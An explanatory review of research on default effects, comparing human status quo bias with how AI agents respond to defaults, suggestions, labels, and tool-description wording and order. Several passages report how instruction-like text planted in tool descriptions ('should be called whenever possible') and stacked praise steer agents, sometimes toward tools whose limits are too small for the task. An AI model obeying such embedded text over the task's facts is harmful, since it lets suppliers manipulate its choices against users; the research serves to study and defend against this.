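The company did not assign employees to the two systems at random, and it switched from paper to phone when it dropped the compulsory choice. The old system also gave people a stronger reason to hurry, because anyone who missed the first 30 days had to wait until the following January. That difference should have stopped mattering within a year, but the gap was still 17 points after two years. Other changes to the plan, such as more investment funds and the option to borrow from savings, probably made it more attractive to the later group, so the effect of forcing a choice may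 be larger than 28 points.

Even someone with no present bias may sensibly wait for a quiet afternoon to switch away from a default. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the effort of switching varies from day to day, and a person acts on the first day it falls below a cutoff. The cutoff rises with the distance between the default and what the person wants, so people with more to gain should act sooner. The company's records fit this prediction, since employees who went on to choose higher savings rates tended to join the plan earlier. Present bias lowers the cutoff, so the person waits longer than they would want to on reflection.

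### The default as a reference point

Samuelson and Zeckhauser named the tendency to stay with the current state "status quo bias" in a 1988 paper. In one of their questionnaires, participants imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among several investments. Some participants read that the inheritance was in cash, and others that most of it was already in one of the investments. Participants chose an investment more often when the money was already in it, although they had read that the costs of moving it were insignificant. Effort is therefore an unlikely cause, but endorsement is still possible, because participants may have assumed that the great-uncle had invested sensibly.

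The usual explanation is loss aversion. Giving up the default feels like a loss, and people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) proposed a thought process that could produce this result. People first think of reasons to keep the default and only then of reasons to switch. The first set of reasons makes the second harder to remember, so people come up with more arguments for the default.

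In their experiments, participants imagined that a contractor had just renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. The bulbs were either incandescent, which cost $9 in total and use more electricity, or fluorescent, which cost $54. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, 190 people typed their thoughts before deciding. When incandescent bulbs were the default, 44% chose them, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were the default. People also listed more thoughts in favour of the installed bulbs, and listed them earlier.

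Neither endorsement nor effort was a good predictor of who kept the default. Participants who agreed that they had chosen what the contractor seemed to want were no more likely to have kept the default. In a second experiment, people who decided quickly chose the default about as often as people who took longer (57% and 62%). But Dinner and colleagues measured these two causes without varying them. People may also not know, or not admit, that they followed a contractor's lead.

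In the third experiment, some participants had to list arguments for the default bulb first, and others had to list arguments for the alternative first. When the default's arguments came first, the share of people choosing a given bulb differed by 39 points depending on which bulb was the default. When the alternative's arguments came first, the difference was 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect.

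Another reading is that the two influences cancelled out. Suppose the default moves choices by 23 points, about as much as it did in the first two experiments, and the order of thoughts separately moves them by 16. The difference would be 39 points when the two push in the same direction and 7 when they push in opposite directions. On this reading, the order of thoughts matters, but the default does not work through it. The experiment had only about 30 people in each of its four groups, too few to tell which reading is right. All three experiments also used the same imaginary light bulbs.

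The Afghan savings data are hard to explain with a simple reference point. If employees had used their usual take-home pay as the reference point, those with a 5% default and no match should have felt the deduction as a loss and cancelled it. Yet 36% of them were still contributing exactly 5% after two months. Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule out a more complicated reference-point explanation, in which employees adopted both their new savings and their new take-home pay as reference points as soon as they learned the lottery result.

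### What each reason predicts

Which changes should weaken a default depends on which of the four reasons keeps people with it, and a developer could make similar changes for an AI agent. In the table below, "free" means switching takes no time, work or thought. When everyone has to choose, each option takes one click, but people can still see which one was the standard. "Reframed" means the options stay the same but the wording presents a different one as the starting point, such as "your money is in fund B; would you like to move it to fund A?"

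| Reason for staying | If people distrust the source | If switching is free | If everyone has to choose | If the default is reframed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied endorsement | Effect shrinks or reverses | No change | Effect remains | Changes only if the wording seems to recommend something else |
| Effort cost | No change | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | No change |
| Inertia | No change | Procrastination ends, but inattention continues | Effect disappears | No change |
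| Reference point | No change | No change | Effect remains if one option still feels like the current one | Effect moves to the new starting point |

One change can affect several of these reasons at once. For example, a warning that the source is untrustworthy may also make people pay attention to a choice they had been ignoring.

The end of the Afghan study came close to testing a forced choice. After six months, the company ended all matching contributions and asked every employee whether they wanted to continue saving, with no default. The clearest comparison is among employees who had never received a match, because their incentives didn't change. Among them, 34% of those whose default had been to save nothing chose to save, compared with 50% of those whose default had been 5%. The gap had been 47 points after two months and was now 16, so about two-thirds of it disappeared when people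 had to decide. This is consistent with people staying with defaults because of inertia and the effort of switching.

The remaining 16 points could reflect a reference point, or the default may have changed what some employees wanted by giving them experience of saving. Employees who started with the 5% default had spent months living on slightly less money, and in the final survey they were more likely to say they could afford to save.

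## Do AI agents follow defaults more than people do?

AI agents often follow defaults more than people do, and some models accept every default. The gap is smaller or absent for some stronger models that reason before they act. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show bad judgement, because accepting was usually a good or harmless choice in the two main experiments on defaults. The better evidence that nudges mislead agents comes from suggestions, which lowered at least one model's score.

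### The basket game

The most detailed comparison uses a game that the psychologists Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths published in 2023 to study how nudges affect people. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh gave the game to 14 language models and compared their choices with those of Callaway's participants. Their 2025 preprint from the same project, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, covered eight models. The figures below come from the 2026 article unless the text names the preprint.

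The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. Each prize is worth a stated number of points, and these values always add up to 30. Each cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket, from 0 to 10, and is hidden at first. The player can reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The score is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent revealing cells.

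Suppose a small game has these hidden contents:

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize A (20 points each) | 6 | 4 |
| Prize B (10 points each) | 5 | 8 |

Basket 1 is worth 170 points and basket 2 is worth 160. A player who spends 4 points to reveal the two A cells sees that basket 1 has more of the valuable prize, chooses it, and finishes with 166. On average, picking at random earns 150 points and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

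People played by clicking on a grid. The models received the table as text, with question marks for hidden cells, and had tools for revealing a cell and selecting a basket. People had little at stake, since 30 points were worth one cent.

Cherep and colleagues tested all four of Callaway's nudges:

- **Default:** before revealing anything, the player can accept or decline one particular basket.
- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket at the start, or adds a new one after the player has made a provisional choice. Either way, it reveals one high-value cell in that basket for free.
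- **Highlighting:** revealing a cell in one randomly chosen row costs 1 point instead of 3.
- **Free information:** six cells are already open at the start. In the best version, a mathematical model of human decision-making picks three of them to be as useful as possible.

### How often agents took the default

In games without a default, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time. Most models were close to that figure. When the game offered the basket as a default, the rates rose:

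| Player | Chose the default basket |
|---|---|
| People | 88% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini, Claude 3 Haiku | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 Mini | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No significant difference from people |

In the preprint, the remaining two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were at about 90%.

The rate for people was already so close to 100% that no model could exceed it by more than 12 percentage points. The default raised the rate by 37 points for people and by about 49 points for a model that went from the human baseline to 100%. Asking the models to think step by step, or showing them examples of human games, did not remove the difference.

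### Was accepting the default a mistake?

"Hypersensitive" implies that the models reacted too much. The word is no longer in the 2026 article's title, but it still appears in the text. Whether the word is accurate depends on how good the default was.

The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of how much each was worth. That is usually a good basket, especially when the prizes have similar values. In the example above, the default would be basket 2, which has 12 prizes to basket 1's 11. It is the worse basket, but a player who accepts it uses no points on looking and gets 160, only 6 fewer than the careful player.

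In the preprint, the four models that accepted every default earned an average of 179.54 points and people earned 174.92, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without a default, people earned about 161 points and the 14 models in the later article earned between 143 and 167. Almost any of these players would therefore have done better, on average, by accepting every default than by searching for a basket, so judged by points alone, people declined defaults too often. The clearest case is GPT-4o Mini, which used so many points to reveal whole rows and columns that it did worse than random choice. Accepting the default raised its average by about 37 points.

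Cherep and colleagues reply that a model can score well even if its decision process is bad. A model that always accepts the default will do well when defaults are good and badly when they are not. The researchers therefore separated the games in which the default was the best basket from those in which it was not. Most models accepted the default at similar rates in both.

People accepted the offer less often than most models, but they did not distinguish between good and bad defaults either. Every cell was still hidden when the offer came, so they had little way to tell the difference. These games show that the models accepted without checking, but not that checking would have been worthwhile. A fairer test of whether a model accepts too readily would be a game where the default is usually poor and the practice rounds make this clear.

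Similar overall rates can also come from quite different behaviour. Unless it had seen examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined the opening offer every time. It then looked at some cells and often chose the basket it had declined, which brought its overall rate close to the human one.

### Suggestions and worse baskets

A suggestion is a better test because the game picks the suggested basket at random. People chose an early suggestion 35% of the time, about twice the 17% expected from a random pick among six baskets. Eight of the 14 models chose it significantly more often than people did. In the preprint, GPT-4o chose it 64% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 99%.

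People accepted late suggestions less often, 25% of the time. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3 Mini 7%. Cherep and colleagues see the models' large differences in acceptance between early and late suggestions as a fault, since timing does not change a basket's value. But some drop is reasonable, because by the time a late suggestion arrives, the player has already found a basket that looks good, and a randomly suggested one is less likely to beat it. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on either kind of suggestion.

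The free cell gives the player real information, so accepting a suggestion isn't always an error. The scores are better evidence. In the preprint, GPT-4o matched people at 171 points in games without suggested baskets. With early suggestions, people still averaged 172, while none of the eight models averaged more than 159, so GPT-4o lost at least 12 points. It lost a similar amount with late suggestions.

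Cherep and colleagues also found that models gave up their provisional choice for a late suggestion that was worse. Because the game has hidden cells, even a careful player will sometimes switch to a basket that looks better but is worse, so their view that this should ideally never happen is too strict. The lost points are stronger evidence because they average over good and bad luck.

### When one row is cheaper

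Highlighting cuts the price of a call by two-thirds, so by the usual definition it is closer to an incentive than a nudge. This makes it the most relevant part of the experiment for a designer interested in tool cost.

Cherep and colleagues recorded whether the player's first reveal came from the cheap row. They count this as the best move if the cheap row also has the most valuable prize, and otherwise as suboptimal. When it was the best move, people started with the cheap row 94% of the time. When it was suboptimal, people did so 57% of the time, while eight models did so between 83% and 100% of the time. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were again close to people. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, started with the cheap row in only 24% and 1% of games, respectively, even when it was the best move.

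The "suboptimal" group includes both serious mistakes and reasonable choices. Suppose the three prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points. A cell in the 16-point row can change a basket's value by up to 160 points, and a cell in the 13-point row by up to 130. If the 13-point row costs less to open, the player gets about four-fifths of the information for a third of the price, so starting there makes sense. If the 1-point row costs less, a cell there can change the value by only 10 points and is barely worth opening.

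The models' earnings suggest that the habit did not lower their scores much. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with the cheap row in every suboptimal case, yet in the preprint its average rose from 165 points without highlighting to 175 with it. People gained about as much, from 169 to 179. Cheaper cells should raise anyone's score, so the gain does not show that Gemini chose well.

The free-information nudge tests whether models respond to the quality of information as well as its price. People averaged 163 points with six random cells open and 175 with the most useful cells open. GPT-5's average rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 however useful the open cells were, so a model can follow every default and still make no use of better information.

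### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model generates to think before it acts. Cherep and colleagues varied it for three of the strongest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. At minimal effort, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time, much like the older models. More effort lowered the rate, and at medium effort all three models took the default less often than people did.

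Early suggestions followed a similar pattern. GPT-5 accepted 64% of them at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, both well above the human rate, but accepted fewer at medium effort. With highlighting, more effort made GPT-5 less likely to start with a cheap but less valuable row, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

Taking fewer defaults was not clearly an improvement. GPT-5 averaged 167 points when it had to find a basket by itself, about 12 fewer than it would have earned by accepting every default. In the games with defaults, it also cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal, and about 100 times as much at medium. A company that chooses the cheapest setting may therefore get an agent that follows defaults much more than published results for the same model suggest.

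### An online supermarket

The basket game is artificial, and Cherep says the effect might look different in real-world settings (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*). Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested a task closer to an agent's ordinary work. They built an online supermarket and had 3,600 simulated shoppers use it through a web browser. Each shopper was a separate run of one of six models.

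In the prompt, the user was planning a meal for friends and still needed a few products. The agent's task was to learn about the products and select the one it preferred in each category. There were six categories, such as milk and pasta, with two products in each. The experiment produced 21,600 choices.

A third of the agents saw a plain shop. Another third saw a shop with one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product in each category presented as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues balanced which product got the nudge, so an agent that ignored it would choose the nudged product half the time on average. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with high reasoning.

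| Shop | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer-satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

These percentages are statistical estimates for a typical agent. Because agents varied, the raw shares are probably a few points closer to 50%. Even so, the default effect without reasoning is about 42 points, larger than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found in published studies of people.

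Halimeh and colleagues had predicted from a theory of human thinking that reasoning would have opposite effects on defaults and labels. If a default works because people do not deliberate, deliberation should weaken its effect. A label works only if the shopper takes in the information on it, so deliberation should strengthen its effect. They conclude that reasoning changes what an agent is susceptible to but does not remove its susceptibility.

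The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The paper reports that high reasoning made agents about 70% more susceptible to the label, but that figure is the increase in the odds of choosing the labelled product. The share of agents choosing it rose by only about two percentage points, because that share was already near 100%.

Following the label is also probably not a weakness. Someone who knows little else about two cartons of milk has a good reason to buy the one that customers liked more. An agent that thinks longer and then gives more weight to relevant evidence is arguably doing its job. Following the label would be a problem if the label were false or if the user wanted something else, but the experiment tested neither case.

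### Differences between models

The six models differ widely in how they respond to defaults, which the average does not show. The table gives the estimated share of choices that followed each nudge, first without reasoning and then with high reasoning. Some of the label figures are calculated from the coefficients that Halimeh and colleagues published.

| Model | Default: none → high | Label: none → high |
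|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 100% → 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → 100% |

High reasoning eliminated the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, bringing its rate to about the 50% expected by chance. The rate fell by 11 points for GPT-5.4 and 5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It barely changed for the other three models, so turning on reasoning does not reduce the effect much in every model.

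Halimeh and colleagues tentatively suggest that reasoning weakens the effect of defaults mainly in each company's larger model. But the effect fell by only 2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger of the two Claude models, and three models of each size are too few to establish a pattern.

Newer models were not reliably more resistant either. Several of the models tested in the supermarket are more recent than any in the basket game, yet with reasoning switched off, all six kept the default at least 84% of the time. None of the experiments in this section covers models released since September 2026. Companies also update models without changing their names, so the exact percentages may not hold even for models with the same name.

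### The human shoppers

The supermarket copies an experiment on people. In *Who can be nudged?*, Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues ran two experiments that asked 1,561 people to imagine they had invited friends to dinner and still needed six products. The shop had the same categories. Some people saw preselected products, and others saw a label showing the highest recommendation rate. Both nudges worked. People who enjoy effortful thinking were less susceptible to the default, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent.

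Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than these people did. To decide how many people they needed, Ingendahl and colleagues used rough estimates from earlier studies with the same kind of task. Those estimates imply that a typical person chooses the nudged product about 59% of the time. Agents kept a default 92% of the time when they didn't reason. The comparison is only approximate, because the 59% was an assumption made before the experiment, not its result.

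Ingendahl and colleagues had also tested the products beforehand to check that consumers liked the two in each category about equally. This helps measure small effects on people, but it means that users lost almost nothing by keeping the default. Even Thaler and Sunstein's Econ, who responds only to incentives, could keep every default in this shop without making a mistake. Much the same was true of the doctors who kept the generic-drug default.

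The supermarket results therefore show that agents use a default to break a tie, but not that they would keep a product that was worse, more expensive, or one the user had asked them to avoid. However, human shoppers judged the two products equal, and some models may have preferred one of them. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned at length, it went back to choosing the preselected product half the time, which suggests that it had found other reasons to choose.

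### Accepting an offer and leaving a box ticked

The word "default" means different things in the two experiments. In the basket game, one option was put forward, and the agent had to call a tool to accept or decline it. Nothing happened if it did neither, so the agent had to make a choice. In the supermarket, the preselected product stayed selected if the agent did nothing, and replacing it took a click.

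A model that accepted every default basket had to respond to each offer, so it cannot have overlooked them. In the supermarket, however, an agent could have gone to the checkout without comparing the products, although the prompt told it to learn about them. Some of the 92% may come from agents that never made a separate decision about each product.

The experiments also differed in how much effort it took to leave the default. Accepting a basket ended the game, while declining it could lead to about ten more calls, each of which deducted points. Changing a product in the supermarket took one action and had no other penalty. Neither experiment varied this effort while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether agents stay with the default because they trust it or because it saves steps.

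The refund agent's payment-route field, preset to "direct", is like the preselected product, while a message asking the agent to accept or decline direct payment is like the default basket. An agent tested with only one of these designs may behave differently with the other.

### Nudges when the options differ

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on how much ties matter in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software, ABxLab, changes web pages before an agent sees them. They used it to run more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart.

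ABxLab tested nudges that were lines of text under a product's name, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. It did not test defaults. The researchers first used ordinary pairs of products, then pairs with the same customer rating and price. The table shows how many percentage points the nudges added to a product's chance of being chosen.

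| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 10 |
| People | 10 | Not tested |

The same kinds of text influenced GPT-5 about four times as much when it could not choose based on rating and price. The supermarket's defaults would probably also have less effect if one product in each category were clearly better.

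Some of these lines are not nudges in the strict sense. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had the second-largest effect, after the Wirecutter line, changes what the user gets for the money. A Wirecutter recommendation, if true, is also real information.

The models responded to ratings and prices far more than people did. In ordinary pairs, a higher rating made o4 Mini 81 points more likely to choose a product. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. The 30 people in the study were only 5 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product and 9 points more likely to choose the cheaper one, and neither effect was statistically significant.

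Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, but people's weak response is also odd, since most shoppers care about price. The participants may have chosen mainly by taste, because they could consider which product they would like to own. An agent shopping for a user it knows nothing about can use little besides the rating, the price and the text on the page. This difference alone could make the agent look several times as sensitive to them as a person.

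More worryingly, when Cherep and colleagues varied the gaps in price and rating between products, the size of the gap hardly mattered. Even doubling the price had only a modest effect on the agents' choices. The agents seemed to apply something close to a yes-or-no rule, such as taking the cheaper product, without weighing how much cheaper it was. Some agents' choices also depended heavily on which product they had viewed first. In ordinary pairs, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first one by 89 points.

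### When the user states a preference

In most of these experiments, the user had not said what mattered to them. Cherep and colleagues also gave six models a sentence about the user, such as that the user was on a tight budget or did not trust expert recommendations.

A single sentence about the user's preferences changed the results dramatically. When the user distrusted experts, the nudges had almost no effect, and in some cases they made agents less likely to choose the nudged product. When the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents chose the nudged product almost every time and paid little attention to rating or price. Sentences about price and ratings had similar effects. Cherep and colleagues compare these sentences to switches, because the agents decided according to the stated preference and accepted whatever trade-offs resulted.

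A plain instruction may therefore be enough for a designer who wants an agent to ignore a default or a label. But a user on a tight budget may still prefer to pay a dollar more for a much better product, and an agent that treats the preference for low prices as a hard rule will choose the cheaper one.

The refund agent's instruction to send large refunds for review is at least as explicit as these preferences. In ABxLab, however, choosing a product that matched the user's preferences took agents the same few clicks as choosing any other. To follow its rule, the refund agent may have to make more calls, wait longer or cope with failures.

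## How do a tool's description, position and format change which tool an agent picks?

When tools are equally good, their descriptions and their order in the list can largely decide which one an agent picks. In paired tests on two small models, adding a few phrases of praise to a tool's description raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. Praise never led these models to pick a tool that covered the wrong country or language, but it did lead them to pick tools whose limits were too small for the task. Separately from influencing the choice between equally good tools, a well-designed interface can also help an agent do a task correctly.

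### What the model sees

A model picks a tool by its name, description and inputs, which serve as signifiers. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, point out that nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. A person who pulls a door handle finds out at once whether the door opens, but a model can't check a description before calling the tool.

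How a tool is presented matters most where suppliers compete. In the usual process, as *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, software searches a large collection of tools and puts a short list into the prompt, and the model picks one. Many suppliers charge for each call, so they have a reason to write descriptions that get their tools picked.

### Adding a sentence to a description

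Faghih and colleagues took 258 requests from a standard test of tool calling, each with one tool that could answer it. They gave the model two copies of that tool, one with an edited description, and ran each request twice so that each copy was listed first once. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
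|---|---|---|
| The tool "should be called whenever possible" | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The tool is the most effective one for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both of these claims | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| The tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Over 100,000 users trust the tool | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several additions together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The number of users in the claim hardly mattered. With GPT-4.1, claiming 10,000 users gave a ratio of 1.25 and claiming 10 million gave 1.27. Similarly, the size of a price difference hardly affected the shopping agents in ABxLab.

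Telling the model to call a tool whenever possible is more like an instruction than a cue. Developers train models to follow instructions, so part of the effect probably comes from that training. The effect also appeared in o4-mini, a reasoning model, which in a larger set of requests correctly used the copy with both claims 87% of the time and never used the original correctly.

The additions changed which copy the model used, but not how well it did the task. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 81% of cases both when the two copies were identical and when one had several additions. Even usage examples, which are meant to help models call a tool properly, shifted choices without raising the success rate.

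### Praise that contains no information

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested ordinary sales language. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings that described the same function, and it had to call exactly one tool. In the main test, Wang added praise or a technical specification to one listing, evened out the lengths with neutral filler, and ran each pair in both orders.

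The core experiments used two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang preregistered the experiments, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but kept the record in the project's own files rather than in a public registry. The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share of picks, in percentage points.

| Addition | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
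| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | 31 | 39 |
| Popularity among developers | 18 | 16 |
| Endorsement by experts | 7 | 24 |
| Promised outcome ("Leave your users delighted") | 6 | 4 |
| All four kinds of praise | 44 | 43 |
| Checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid | 28 | 40 |

With all four kinds of praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%. The smallest effects in the table may be due to chance, because neither expert endorsement nor promised outcomes had a significant effect on GPT-5.4-nano after correcting for multiple tests.

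Wang set aside three of the 14 applications and tested them only after finalising the analysis. Stacked praise worked in those three too, adding 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect there, but the test was too small to detect effects below about 16 to 26 points. All the preregistered results are provisional, because independent raters have not finished checking that the praise makes no factual claims.

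Wang concludes that the agents gave a checkable claim no more weight than a superlative. But someone who only wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow has little reason to care about a 9 km grid, so an agent could reasonably treat the specification as another vague sign of quality. A more serious test is whether praise can outweigh a fact that matters to the task.

An earlier, exploratory study by Wang compared sales-heavy descriptions with neutral ones in five models. All five picked the tool with the sales-heavy description more often, from 68% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% with DeepSeek-V3. These descriptions were also longer and implied better performance, and Wang had chosen applications where earlier effects were large. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Adding one kind of praise at a time hardly changed Claude's choices.

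### First place in the list

When Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini two identical tool listings, both models picked the first about 86% of the time. Faghih and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-4.1, which correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, and in Qwen2.5-7B, which never used the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite preference in Wang's exploratory study, picking the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time.

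Always picking the first of two identical tools doesn't harm the user, since the model has to break the tie somehow, but it may be unfair to the supplier listed second. The gap for GPT-5.4-nano also shrank as the listings differed more. It was 47 points when the listings were equivalent but worded differently, and zero when only one tool covered the country or language in the request.

Position affects the choice more when the tools are harder to compare. In one set of trials, the tool whose description praised it had a numerical limit too small for the task, while the plainly described tool could do the job. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool about 85% of the time when it was listed second, but only about 14% of the time when it was listed first, a reversal of the model's usual preference for the first slot. A developer who tested only one order could therefore conclude that the model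 reads limits well or that it ignores them, depending on which order they tested.

Praise can also outweigh position. GPT-5.4-nano picked a fully praised tool listed second 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool listed first. For GPT-5.4-mini, praise and first position had about the same effect.

### Five interchangeable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues tested how seven models choose among real tools from a commercial marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and gave the models 100 requests per group that all five tools could answer.

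The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, D, E, A and so on, so that each tool occupied each position once. This separates a preference for a tool from a preference for a position. A model that always picks tool A will pick every position equally often, while one that always picks the first position will pick every tool equally often.

They measured bias as the distance from an even split, which with five tools is 20% of the picks each. They added up how far each tool's share was from 20% and halved the total. If one tool gets 60% of the picks and the other four get 10% each, the bias is (0.4 + 4 × 0.1)/2 = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the picks would have to move to make the split even. A model that always picks the same tool scores 0.8. They calculated position bias the same way, using each position's share of the picks.

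| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The average of the two kinds of bias is between 0.33 and 0.38 for every model except Qwen3, which scores 0.25. A model that always picked the same tool, or always picked the first position, would average 0.4. Most of these models were therefore about as far from an even split as a model following one of those rules. When they did not strongly favour one tool, they tended to rely on position.

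The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices. Replacing the descriptions with random text changed the choices much more than replacing the names did. However, it did not spread the choices more evenly across the tools, so the preferences do not depend only on readable differences between them.

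Training may also affect which tool a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the listing had not changed. A designer could mistake this effect of training for an effect of the description.

Blankenstein and colleagues also found that promotional words had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict Wang. The results probably differ because the methods did. Blankenstein's team compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways, so a moderate effect of praise would be hard to see. Wang changed only the praise, which is a much better test of whether praise works but exaggerates how much it matters in a marketplace where tools also differ in other ways.

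In their remedy, a small model first lists the tools that can handle the request, and ordinary software then picks one at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's average bias fell from 0.38 to 0.09. Picking at random makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. It would ignore differences in price or reliability, and it would be a poor way to choose between the refund agent's review and payment tools.

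### When the praised tool cannot do the job

Wang also tested pairs in which the praised tool was unsuitable. In some pairs, that tool didn't cover the request, such as a US-only weather tool for a request about Nairobi. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never picked a tool with this kind of limit, with or without praise.

Numerical limits were different. Without praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with too small a limit in 16% of trials. With all four kinds of praise, it did so in 51%. GPT-5.4-mini went from 0% to 21% on the two applications it ran. The results for GPT-5.4-nano varied by task:

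| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Wrong picks, no praise → praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% → 35% |
| Email 120 people at once | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% |

The model did no better than chance on the file task even without praise, perhaps because it had to compare megabytes with gigabytes. Wang suggests that limits mislead more when they are in different units from the request or when the shortfall is small, but notes that there were too few tasks to establish the cause. The preregistered analysis also did not include the split between coverage and numerical limits.

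In the exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, while the other three models tested never did.

The numerical results are the clearest evidence in these experiments that presentation can make an agent choose badly, because the facts were in the prompt and the model usually used them when there was no praise. Many people would probably make the same mistake with a long list of tools, but Wang did not test people, so the experiments can't show whether agents are more easily misled than people are.

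### Fields, labels and warnings

The same information can appear as a sentence or as a labelled field, such as "Capability limit: Maximum recipients per message: 500". Wang compared the two formats on tasks with numerical limits. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the listings were in prose and included praise for the weaker tool, and 88% when they used labelled fields and no praise.

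Two things changed between those conditions. The table separates them, using the share of trials in which the model picked the capable tool.

| Format | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Fields barely helped when there was no praise, so the model could already find the limit in a sentence. Their main benefit was to keep praise from obscuring the limit. GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing from the fields and improved only when Wang removed the praise.

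In the exploratory study, adding a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing also cut that tool's share of picks by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, but by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 still picked the tool in more than half of the trials; in Claude Sonnet 4.6, its share fell from 63% to 34%. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), whom Wang cites, found that clearer labels also reduced people's clicks on search advertisements. The agent results come from three consumer applications, and some of the drops could be due to chance if other applications vary as much as these do.

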